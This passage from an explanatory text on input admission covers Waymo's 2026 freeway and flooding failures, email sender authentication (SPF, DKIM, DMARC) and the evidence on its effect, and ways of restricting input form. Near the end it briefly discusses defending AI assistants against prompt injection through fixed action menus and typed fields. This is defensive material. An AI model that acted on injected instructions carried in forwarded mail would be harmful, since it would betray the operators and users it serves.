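Waymo paused its San Francisco service twice in November, and the two pauses differed mainly in timing. On 18 November, it stopped service at about 11 a.m., after its cars had blocked flooded junctions. One car stood in the middle of a flooded crossing while other drivers went around it, and another stopped in the road and told its passenger to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On Monday, 23 November, Waymo paused at 4 a.m. because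 of approaching storms. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* quotes the mayor as saying that the city and the company had discussed the forecasts for several days. Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews and essential city work.

Waymo's California domain included heavy rain on both dates. On 18 November the cars stopped, so they seem to have detected the water, but they blocked traffic. The San Antonio car had made the opposite mistake by not stopping. An operator that makes its cars stop more readily for water should expect more of them to stop in junctions, unless it also changes where they stop. The news reports don't establish whether such a software change caused the November stoppages.

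### Detecting a change from inside the car

Limits set in advance can't cover everything, so the car must also detect changes as it drives. On a freeway, it has to recognise a closed lane in time and give the closure enough weight against everything else it must avoid, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do in 2026.

The table draws on Waymo's recall filings, Kelety's (2026) Associated Press report, and two later accounts of the November filing: *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

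| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software of all affected driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway trips begin to return |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
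| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo makes changes to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off freeway lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The DMV makes its order public, and Waymo pauses freeway service in all its markets |
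| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo said the May incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Both failures happened inside the domain, but they need different fixes. Better recognition won't help a car that detects the cones but still drives between them to avoid something else.

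The filing NHTSA received on 17 June described the planned remedy only in general terms. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo reported that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. A ride in May shows why this was needed. The passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up through a construction zone with police in the distance. The police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

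The incidents in October and November came after this remedy. The remedy may have failed in some situations, or it may have reduced the failure rate without preventing every incident across a busy service. Waymo had also added Austin to its freeway network in September. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the remedy helped without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

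The failures were rare. Waymo says it serves more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.6 million in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, so the eight incidents in that period amount to roughly one per 330,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, because most trips probably didn't use a freeway. But even at one incident per 30,000 freeway trips, a company could drive the 25,000 test miles that California normally requires for an expansion without seeing a failure, so a short test after an update can't show that a problem of this kind has gone away.

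The November dates are also uncertain. The DMV's spokesman placed three cars in the Burlingame construction zone on 5 November, while according to the federal filing, three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These may be separate events, or one event with two dates. If the 9 November date is correct, Waymo's changes of 6 November failed within three days.

The incident on 6 November was different. Police were carrying out a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop all the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before police blocked it. Freeways and other traffic were inside the domain. The car must have detected the patrol cars, because it tried to go around them, but it apparently treated them as slow vehicles and missed the instruction their movements conveyed. The traffic break could be classed as mishandled or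 undetected, depending on whether the thing to detect is the vehicles or the instruction.

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. This collision also happened inside the domain. A human driver would normally assume that an officer who disappears behind a van is still there. On-board monitoring needs the same kind of memory, because a condition can continue after the sensors stop detecting it. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November.

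California's order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and said they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. To have the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This was Waymo's second freeway pause since it launched the service in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

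Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. It said it would continue testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It described the two November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

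The DMV could have gone further and suspended Waymo's permit once the company filed the closed-lane recall in November. Its rules allow an immediate suspension for vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system, and this recall appears to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Instead, the cars may still use California's ordinary streets.

Freeway service had not resumed by 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the pause affects five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Passengers in those areas can still order a car, but trips between distant districts or to an airport may take much longer on local streets, according to *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* in the Polish newspaper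 Rzeczpospolita. For now, Waymo has gone back to a geofence that excludes every freeway, a blunt restriction that works without the car having to recognise a cone.

### Remote assistance

A remote driver takes over driving the car, while a remote assistant gives it information or instructions and leaves the driving to its software. The California DMV allows both responses when a car is outside its domain, and either worker may request that the car stop in a minimal risk condition.

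Enforcing the boundary while the car is moving depends on a working connection. California requires driverless cars to have a two-way link to staff, with continuous monitoring and a redundant communications network. The manufacturer must also explain what the car does if the link fails or deteriorates.

Even with a perfect link, a remote assistant needs time to understand a scene. At 65 miles per hour a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be well inside a construction zone before the assistant has worked out what the cones mean. Remote assistance is more useful once the car has slowed or stopped. This fits Waymo's June remedy, which made more assistance available to cars that had already entered a freeway construction zone.

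A car won't request help with a problem it hasn't detected. The cars in Phoenix hadn't recognised the ramp-closure signs, so nothing prompted them to call for help. To catch problems that the cars miss, the control room must check for them itself, for example by comparing each car's position with a list of closures. The San Antonio car was better placed to request help because it had detected the water, but Waymo's account doesn't mention any request.

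A further limit is the number of staff. If N cars each ask for help λ times an hour, and each request takes s minutes, the average number of busy workers is

Nλs/60.

In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, where each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a worker two minutes, about eight workers are busy at any time. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car asks for help at a dark junction every three minutes, the same fleet needs about 333 workers. Few companies would keep that many on duty, and cars waiting for an answer may block the junctions. An operator should therefore base its staffing on the worst event that could affect all its cars at once, or make sure that the cars can handle that event without asking for help.

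Since July 2026, California has also required manufacturers of driverless cars to certify that emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the car. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This is likely to be more useful than an exclusion zone to a fire crew behind a stopped taxi.

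### Why stopping can be dangerous

As a last resort, the car stops in a minimal risk condition. A stopped robot in an Amazon warehouse mostly gets in the way of other robots, but a stopped car on a public road can block an ambulance, cause a collision, or leave its passenger in rising water. The operator has to weigh the risks of stopping against those of driving on.

How dangerous it is to stop the car depends largely on where it stops. A driver approaching from behind at 65 miles per hour, who reacts in one and a half seconds and brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 104 metres to stop. If a bend or fog hides the stopped car until the driver is closer than that, the driver must swerve or hit it. The same stop on a quiet residential street may be only a nuisance.

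The California DMV therefore requires more than the ability to brake. A manufacturer must describe how a car whose driving system fails will, as far as practicable, move a safe distance from the active lanes, and how it can continue to a place where it can make a controlled stop. For driverless cars, the manufacturer must also explain what its staff will do after the car stops. "Minimal" risk means the lowest risk among the options available at that moment, so a car with no good place to stop may still be in considerable danger.

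A power cut that left 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity on the weekend before Christmas 2025 showed what happens when many cars have to stop in bad places. Videos showed some Waymo cars turning on their hazard lights and stopping abruptly at dark traffic lights, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to steer around them. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, and the company paused its service during the cut, according to KTVU.

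Waymo's California domain contained no exception for power cuts or dark traffic lights, so both were inside it by default. The hazard lights suggest that at least some cars detected a problem and responded badly. The others may have detected it too late or been unable to resolve it, and the videos don't show which. A forecast would not have helped much, but the control room could have learned of the power cut from the first few cars and told the rest to pull over before they reached a junction.

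City officials had complained about unexplained stops before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Such stops are more serious in a fleet, because the cars run similar software and may all respond to a shared problem in the same way. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city in spring 2026. The article gives no cause, so the cars may have met something outside their domain, mishandled something inside it, or had a fault unrelated to the road. A safety assessment that considers only one stopped car at a time would miss most of the effect of so many stopping together.

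Making cars stop less readily or move off sooner creates the opposite danger. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. School buses were inside the domain and the cars had detected them, but they moved too soon. Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. According to The Straits Times, the regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether the recall update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place. Before an operator changes when its cars stop or start again, it needs to test the new version on both blocked junctions and school buses.

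## Checking who sent the input: email authentication

A mail server can refuse a message before any person or program reads it, so email is a good place to study rules about senders. The same rules could protect a spam filter or an AI assistant that answers a company's mail. But these rules require a way to establish who sent a message, and email began without one. The protocol that servers use to pass messages to each other dates from 1982 and lets the sending computer put any address in the "From" line.

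Engineers have since added three checks. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the internet domain lists the sending server's address. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks whether a cryptographic signature is valid. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects the other two checks to the sender that the recipient sees. The IETF, the body behind most of the internet's technical standards, published the current DMARC standard, RFC 9989, in May 2026 as *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026).

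### One message through three checks

Suppose the company that owns example.com emails an invoice from a server with the network address 192.0.2.10. The message carries two sender addresses. The "From" line shows billing@example.com. The envelope address, which most recipients never see, is bounce@mail.example.com, and servers use it to return undeliverable mail.

The company has published three records in the DNS, the public directory of internet domains. The DMARC record is Herr and Levine's own example.

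```
mail.example.com
    "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all"

key1._domainkey.example.com
    "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(public key)"

_dmarc.example.com
    "v=DMARC1; p=reject; aspf=r;
     rua=mailto:dmarc-feedback@example.com"
```

For SPF, the receiving server looks up the SPF record for the domain in the envelope address. The entry "ip4:192.0.2.0/28" permits the 16 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.15, so a message from any of them passes. The ending "-all" means every other address fails. An owner who is less sure of the list can write "~all" instead, which gives a "soft fail".

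For DKIM, the company's server has already computed a short digest of the message body and certain header lines, and signed it with a private key. The signature includes the signing domain, example.com, and the key's name, key1. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and uses it to verify the signature. Verification fails if anyone has altered a signed part of the message on the way.

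Neither check involves the visible address, so the receiving server still has to compare. Let a be the internet domain in the "From" line, s the one that SPF validated, and d the one that DKIM validated. Let org(·) give the organisational domain, which is the highest internet domain under the same management. For mail.example.com, that is example.com. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, the message passes DMARC if

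(SPF passes and org(s) = org(a)) or (DKIM passes and org(d) = org(a)).

The invoice meets both conditions, though one would be enough. A "strict" setting requires the two names to be identical, so the SPF condition would fail, because mail.example.com is not example.com.

Now suppose a criminal who owns example.net sends a false invoice in the company's name.

| | Real invoice | False invoice |
|---|---|---|
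| Visible sender | billing@example.com | billing@example.com |
| Envelope sender | bounce@mail.example.com | bounce@example.net |
| SPF | Pass, for mail.example.com | Pass, for example.net |
| DKIM | Pass, for example.com | Pass, for example.net |
| Matches the visible sender? | Yes, both | No, neither |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail |

The false invoice passes SPF and DKIM because the criminal controls example.net and can publish any list or key for it. Only comparing example.net with the visible sender's domain exposes the forgery. Mail counted as having "passed SPF" may therefore include many messages with a forged "From" line.

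With the entry "p=reject", the owner asks receivers to refuse mail that fails. The owner could instead choose "p=quarantine", which marks such mail as suspicious and usually sends it to the spam folder, or "p=none", which expresses no preference. The "rua" entry gives an address for regular reports from receivers. These reports help the owner find forgers and any of its own servers that fail the checks.

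### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass shows that the owner of an internet domain authorised the use of the domain's name in the message. Herr and Levine state that a pass implies nothing about the value of the message or the character of the owner. DMARC also doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign, so an invoice from billing@example.com can pass even if nobody in the billing department wrote it.

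A criminal can often deceive people without forging an internet domain. Many mail programs show the sender's display name more prominently than the address beside it, and a sender can type any display name, such as that of a well-known bank. A criminal can also register a domain that looks like the real one, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. DMARC doesn't cover either trick. It also doesn't cover messages with several domains in the "From" line, and Herr and Levine warn that attackers can use such messages to escape the check. A receiver can close that gap by refusing any message that doesn't have exactly one domain in that line.

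An internet domain owner's mistakes can also let unintended senders pass. Under the relaxed setting, someone who gains control of the DNS records for evil.example.com can send mail as example.com and pass. A long SPF list creates a similar risk, because anyone who can send from a listed address can pass SPF for that internet domain.

In *Lazy Gatekeepers*, Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023) scanned 12.8 million internet domains, using domain lists from January to May 2023. They found SPF records, which list the addresses allowed to send a domain's mail, on 56.5 per cent of the domains. Of these records, 2.9 per cent contained errors, undefined content or useless rules. More seriously, 34.7 per cent of the domains allowed mail from over 100,000 addresses, and a case study showed that such lax records make forgery easier. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators about faulty records, but two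 weeks later the operators had corrected only 3.3 per cent of the entries. An admission rule that relies on SPF therefore depends on records maintained by strangers, many of whom maintain them badly.

### CipherTrust's count of spam that passed

The best-known early evidence against SPF came from CipherTrust, a company that sold an email filter. It analysed about two million messages that more than 1,000 of its customers had received between May and August 2004, according to TechNewsWorld's *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication*. The company's press release, *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), reported that 34 per cent more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF, and that a spam message was three times as likely to pass as to fail.

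CipherTrust's 34 per cent figure could compare numbers of messages or pass rates, which have different implications. Route Fifty's *E-mail sender authentication* reports that nearly 5 per cent of spam came from internet domains with SPF records. It then gives 3.6 per cent as genuine and 1.3 per cent as forged "of those", but these must be shares of all spam because they add up to 4.9 per cent. Their ratio, 2.8, also fits the claim that spam was three times as likely to pass as to fail. A reader's comment on The Internet Patrol, a site about email and internet abuse, gives pass rates of 3.8 per cent for spam and 2.8 per cent for legitimate mail. The spam rate is slightly higher than Route Fifty's, but the ratio between the two pass rates is 1.36, close to CipherTrust's 1.34. The 34 per cent therefore probably compares pass rates.

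Paul Judge, CipherTrust's chief technology officer, said that about 5 per cent of all incoming messages came from internet domains with a valid record, and that slightly more of those messages were spam than legitimate (LinuxSecurity, 2004).

If σ is the share of spam in the whole sample and 34 per cent compares rates, then

P(spam | pass) = 1.34σ / (1.34σ + 1 − σ).

This gives 57 per cent if σ is one half and 84 per cent if σ is 80 per cent. If the figure instead compares numbers of messages, the answer is 1.34/2.34, or 57 per cent, whatever the value of σ. Judge's description and the published rates are consistent if roughly half the sample was spam, so the best single estimate is that 57 per cent of the messages that passed SPF were spam.

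That still doesn't settle whether a pass should have made anyone more suspicious. If half of all mail was spam, a pass raised the probability that a message was spam from 50 to 57 per cent. But if 80 per cent was spam and the 34 per cent compares numbers of messages, a pass lowered it from 80 to 57 per cent. Skoll (2004), in *OT but interesting hopefully*, joked on a mailing list about mail filtering that the solution was to penalise mail that passed. He added that if the figures were true, the filter SpamAssassin would arrive at such a penalty through its own weighting. It would do so only if spam really had the higher pass rate.

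The Internet Patrol replied that nobody had ever claimed SPF would stop spam. Its purpose was to show that a sender had not forged an internet domain, and spam with a genuine return address was easier to trace. CipherTrust largely agreed, since its release called authentication "very effective at stopping spoofing and phishing attacks". The reader who supplied the pass rates pointed out a more important omission, the share of legitimate mail that failed. Without that figure, nobody could tell how strongly a failure suggested spam. For example, if 1.3 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail failed, a failure would multiply the odds that a message was spam by 13.

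Bortzmeyer (2004) called the study "very weak" in *Re*, a reply on a mailing list for North American network operators. He complained that it mentioned records for Sender ID, a related standard backed by Microsoft, before any such records existed. He had found only a few SPF records among the senders of his own spam, and he thought spammers had little reason to publish them while hardly any sites checked them. *RE* (2004), an October message on the SPF discussion list, objected that CipherTrust sold a competing system and that nobody else had found the same figures.

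The charge of self-interest is fair, because CipherTrust stood to gain from the conclusion that authentication wasn't enough without a filter. But "competing" is not quite right, since its filter, IronMail, used SPF as one of more than a thousand signals. The objectors also seem to have missed that the spam classification was not independent of SPF. CipherTrust counted as spam whatever IronMail caught, and IronMail took the SPF result into account.

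Other companies found spammers using SPF, though they also sold filtering. eWeek, which gave CipherTrust's figure as 38 per cent instead of 34, reported that MX Logic had found that 10 per cent of all spam came from domains with SPF records. MSPAlliance (2005) reported that MX Logic examined 17.7 million messages in June 2005 and found that 9 per cent came from internet domains with an SPF record, of which 84 per cent were "spam sending domains". The 84 per cent figure has the same weakness as CipherTrust's, since it would be unremarkable if spam made up a similar share of all mail.

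The October thread also contains an administrator's report that spam fell by 50 to 80 per cent after his servers began rejecting mail that failed SPF. In CipherTrust's sample, the same policy would have removed 1.3 per cent of spam. His servers may have received unusually many forgeries, or something else may also have changed. One organisation's figures are a poor guide to how well a sender check will work for another.

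Later evidence from Microsoft was more favourable to SPF. *Think SPF is widely deployed?*, written when DMARC was new, covers several billion messages over 45 days. Microsoft had already blocked mail from known bad addresses, and 90 per cent of what remained was good. Among messages that passed SPF, 94 per cent were good, compared with 87 per cent of those from internet domains without an SPF record. A pass therefore raised the odds that a message was good from 9:1 to about 16:1, which is useful but far from decisive.

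### Figures from Google and Cloudflare

In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75 per cent. He also announced stricter rules for 2024. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses must authenticate them, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep complaints below a threshold.

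Google later said that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after these rules, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures use the same baseline, the number fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion. Google was reporting on the success of its own policy, and Valimail sells DMARC services and employs Herr, an editor of RFC 9989.

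The larger problem is that Google counted unauthenticated mail, which can fall without any fall in spam or fraud. A spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM drops out of the count but can keep sending, and honest senders who add a missing record drop out too. The figures do show that a large receiver can make senders identify themselves, and everything else a sender check can do depends on that.

Valimail observed 2.5 million internet domains adopting authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, but it says most email marketers chose "p=none" and gave no address for reports. This meets Google's minimum, but these domain owners have not asked anyone to refuse mail that forges their names, and would not learn of the forgeries. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail has been enforcing its rules more strictly since November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

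Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023) found that 89 per cent of unwanted messages passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC, the most quoted recent figure against email authentication. Cloudflare sells email security and recommends that customers add more of it. The sample consisted of messages that Cloudflare's own service had classed as malicious, fraudulent, forged or spam between May 2022 and May 2023.

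The 89 per cent is the share of unwanted messages that pass. A message had to pass only one of the three checks to count, so the criminal's false invoice in the table above would count as a pass even though it fails DMARC. The share of passing messages that are unwanted also depends on how often wanted mail passes, which Cloudflare doesn't give. If 99 per cent of wanted mail passes and half of all mail is unwanted, 47 per cent of passing messages are unwanted, so a pass hardly changes the odds. On the same assumptions, 92 per cent of messages that fail all three checks are unwanted.

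The second result depends heavily on what other filters have already removed. If 90 per cent of the remaining mail is wanted, as in Microsoft's data, the same rates make 45 per cent of the failures legitimate. Microsoft found that most of its outright SPF failures weren't spam. Often the sender was someone on a business trip who had sent mail through the hotel's server. A failed sender check is therefore weaker evidence of spam after a good filter than on unfiltered mail.

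### Sender checks and reputation

Authentication is useful mainly because it lets a filter keep a reliable record of each sender's past behaviour, even though the filter can infer little about a message from a pass. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 messages and criminals send another 1,000 in its name. A filter that goes by the visible name alone finds that half the mail in the bank's name is fraudulent, and it can either block real statements or let the frauds through. With DMARC, the filter can base the bank's reputation only on mail that passes, nearly all of which is good, and treat the failing mail separately.

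Bortzmeyer made this argument in 2004, when he called SPF an "enabler" that gives lists of good and bad senders a better chance of working. A reader of The Internet Patrol who handled abuse complaints for his employer described what happens without sender authentication. He had received several complaints a week for a year, and none concerned a message that had come from the company's network or customers. Microsoft drew a similar conclusion from its data and recommended using SPF mainly to confirm the identity of senders whose mail the recipient already wants, and to let their messages through more quickly, rather than to detect spam.

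Google first requires a sender to prove which internet domain it is using, then measures how often recipients report its mail as spam. It asks senders to keep that rate below 0.1 per cent and never to reach 0.3 per cent, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. Google adds up messages from all parts of the same primary domain, so a sender can't avoid the rules by dividing its mail between, in Google's example, solarmora.com and promotions.solarmora.com.

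Reputation works poorly for senders with no history, and a new internet domain costs little. If a criminal pays 10 dollars for one and sends 50,000 messages before filters catch up, the domain costs a fiftieth of a cent per message. *Sender Authentication* (Wong, 2005), a white paper by the head of the SPF Council, has a section advising spammers to publish SPF records, stop forging other people's domains, and buy their own or reuse expired ones. SPF's supporters planned for spammers to adapt this way, because a spammer with a fixed domain is easier to block than one who forges a different domain each time.

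Cloudflare found newly registered internet domains in 30 per cent of the threats it detected. It counted a domain as new if it was registered or changed hands in the 48 hours before the message. A receiver could delay all mail from such domains for two days. This would catch careless criminals and inconvenience some honest newcomers, but a patient criminal could avoid the delay by registering a domain and waiting before using it.

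Even a sender with a good history can pass on something harmful. When criminals take over a supplier's mailbox, they can send a false invoice from the supplier's real address, within a real correspondence, and the invoice will pass every check. Cloudflare also describes an attack in which the criminal changes a linked page after the email is delivered. The criminal registers a domain, sets up authentication, and sends a link to a harmless page on a Sunday morning. That evening, after the filters have examined the message, the criminal replaces the page with a false login form, before employees return on Monday.

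Requiring a DMARC pass limits who can send mail to an AI assistant but barely limits what the mail can say. A trusted customer can forward a paragraph that a stranger wrote, and the assistant will receive it under the customer's name. An operator who needs predictable text must also restrict its form.

### Forwarding and mailing lists

The checks assume that a message travels directly from the sender's server to the recipient's, but much legitimate mail doesn't. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank that writes to a customer at jones@alumni.example.edu, an address a university provides to former students. The university's server forwards the message to the customer's real mailbox. The receiving server sees the university's network address, which is not on the bank's SPF list, so SPF usually fails. If the university hasn't altered the message, the bank's DKIM signature still verifies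 and DMARC passes.

DKIM can't help if the receiving server refuses a message before checking its DKIM signature. Some servers check SPF at the start of a connection and immediately refuse a message that fails if the sender's record ends in "-all", even if the message would have passed DKIM. The refused message doesn't appear in the DMARC reports, so the bank may never find out.

Mailing lists usually break both SPF and DKIM. A list server forwards each post from its own address, so SPF fails for the author's internet domain. SPF may pass for the list's own domain, but that domain doesn't match the author's in the "From" line. The server may also add a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, which invalidates the author's DKIM signature.

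The damage can reach people who did nothing unusual. Suppose Bob's employer publishes "p=reject" and Bob posts to a mailing list. Some subscribers' mail servers refuse his message. The list software treats each refusal as a sign that the subscriber's address no longer works. After enough refusals it may cancel the subscription, and the subscriber then loses everyone's posts because of a policy that Bob's employer chose.

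Mailing lists have adapted by changing the "From" line. Some replace the author's address with the list's, while others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, so that replies can still reach Bob. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. These changes also weaken the link that DMARC was supposed to protect, since recipients learn to accept mail from Bob under an address that isn't his.

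A technical alternative is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which each forwarding server adds a signed record of the checks the message passed when it arrived. The final receiver can then accept a message with a broken signature if it trusts the forwarder's record. According to Herr and Levine, neither ARC nor any rival method was widely used by May 2026. Google still requires ARC headers on forwarded and mailing-list messages, and exempts those messages from its rule that the visible sender must match. The exemption is sensible, but it leaves part of the decision to the forwarder, whose honesty Google must then judge.

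### The limits on rejection in RFC 9989

RFC 9989 restricts both the domain owners who publish "p=reject" and the receivers who act on it. In these standards, "must not" is a prohibition, while "should not" allows exceptions for good reason.

A domain owner who publishes "p=reject" must sign its mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone, because otherwise ordinary forwarding would get its messages refused. Owners whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "p=reject". If they still want to, they should first publish "p=none" and then "p=quarantine", for at least a month each, and compare the results in the reports. They should also warn their users about mailing lists or tell them not to post there. A bank that sends only statements can therefore use "p=reject" much more safely than a university.

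Receivers must not reject a message solely because the sender's domain has published "p=reject". They must also consider other knowledge, such as the sender's usual pattern of mail or an analysis of the content. If they have none, they must treat the message as if the policy were "p=quarantine". The prohibition appears in the discussion of mailing lists and again in the requirements for full participation in DMARC. An earlier passage on enforcement uses only "should not", but the two stronger passages leave little doubt about what the editors intended.

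Receivers may still reject a message that fails DMARC if they have further evidence against it. *Forget DMARCbis. It’s just DMARC Now*, from EasyDMARC, another seller of DMARC services, reports that Herr has been correcting people who think receivers must now treat every "p=reject" as "p=quarantine" for forwarded mail. Receivers may also refuse a message that passes, because the domain owner's policy is a request and the receiver makes the decision.

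No one enforces these limits. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, and that their own advice is unlikely to change this. Google describes DMARC failure as one of several factors, but says it typically handles messages that fail according to the sending domain's published policy. A domain owner who publishes "p=reject" can expect some receivers to reject every message that fails, whatever the standard requires.

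The standard makes DMARC one factor in the admission rule g(x) rather than the whole rule. The earlier arithmetic supports this, because when 45 per cent of failures are legitimate, a rule that refuses all of them rejects almost as much wanted mail as unwanted. Quarantine loses less wanted mail, because recipients can still find it if they look in the spam folder.

### Failures in the DNS

All three checks depend on DNS lookups, so a DNS error can block legitimate mail. Google may reject a message if DNS has no entry mapping the sending server's IP address to a name, or if that name doesn't map back to the same address. A company that forgets this entry when it moves to a new server can have its mail to Gmail rejected even if its SPF list and DKIM signature are correct.

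Mistakes in the records can be harder to notice. A DMARC record must begin with exactly "v=DMARC1". If an administrator writes "dmarc1" or puts another entry first, receivers must ignore the whole record, and the owner loses its protection without warning. SPF records can fail if they require more than ten lookups. Owners often include the lists of several outside mail services, and each list adds lookups. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 13 per cent of SPF records invalid, most often because they required too many lookups.

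If a temporary fault keeps a DNS server from answering, the message has neither passed nor failed DMARC, and the receiver can't apply the owner's policy. Admitting such mail unchecked would give an attacker a reason to block the DNS replies, while refusing it permanently would lose mail in every DNS outage. Herr and Levine leave the decision to the receiver. If it chooses to wait, they recommend returning a temporary error code so that the sending server tries again later. The message then arrives late, as long as the DNS is working again before the sending server gives up.

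## Fixing the form of the input: menus, quality checks and allowlists

Restricting the form of an input limits what even a trusted sender can pass on. The form can range from a closed menu of a few inputs to free text, which allows almost anything.

| Form of input | What it removes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Closed menu | Everything except the listed choices | A wrong choice, or the nearest choice when none is right |
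| Typed fields | Values of the wrong kind or outside the range | A false value that looks plausible |
| Formal grammar | Any input that breaks the stated structure | Well-formed input with a false or harmful meaning |
| Image quality check | Dark, blurred or badly framed pictures | A sharp picture of something unfamiliar |
| Allowlist of sources | Everything from unlisted places | Anything that a listed source publishes or passes on |
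| Free text | Nothing, apart from excess length | Everything else |

When inputs consist of symbols, an operator can measure how tight a rule is by counting the inputs it admits. If a rule admits N distinct inputs, each input can carry at most log₂ N bits of information into the system. In a hypothetical refund service, a menu of three reasons admits 3 inputs, or about 1.6 bits. Adding a field for an eight-digit order number raises the count to 300 million, or about 28 bits. A text box that takes 1,000 characters, each one of 95 printable symbols, allows about 6,570 bits. A developer can test all three menu choices in a minute and the order numbers by their edge cases, but neither method can cover the text box.

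The count limits how much an outsider can convey but not how much harm can result, since a single yes or no can release a payment. It is also of little use for photographs, because even a strict quality check admits an enormous number of them. The lower half of the table is therefore only in approximate order.

### Menus and typed fields

A menu suits a service whose operator can list the requests in advance. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a customer-service chatbot whose language model only translates each request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as fetching a link to the last order. The customer types freely, but the rest of the software receives only the chosen action. In a related version, the system compares each request with a list of requests an honest customer might make and blocks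 anything too dissimilar. This check would also block an honest request that the developers hadn't thought of.

Putting a model in front of the menu makes it easier to use, but can hide the fact that no option fits. Customers who read the menu themselves can see when nothing suits them, whereas a model may pick the nearest option without their noticing. The operator can reduce this risk by showing the customer the chosen action before carrying it out, and by including a "none of these" option that leads to a person. The share of customers who choose that option is a running measure of how often the menu lacks what they need.

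Typed fields admit more than a menu because each field takes any value of a declared kind, such as a date or a whole number from 1 to 99. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to a booking assistant that can see when its user is free but can't read the descriptions of calendar events, which other people may have written. For a medical chatbot, they suggest recording a patient's symptoms in a structured form with no open-ended answers. They expect the chatbot to keep most of its usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. That is a lot to assume, because a patient who feels "a strange heaviness" has to choose between pain and weakness, and the doctor then receives a definite answer that doesn't show the patient's doubt.

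A combination of fields can also be wrong even when each field is valid on its own, as when a traveller enters a return date before the departure date. A rule that checks the whole input can catch that.

### Grammars that reject what they cannot parse

A formal grammar is an exact description of every valid input. For the refund service it might read:

```
request = "REFUND " order " " reason
order   = eight digits
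reason  = "late" | "damaged" | "wrong item"
```

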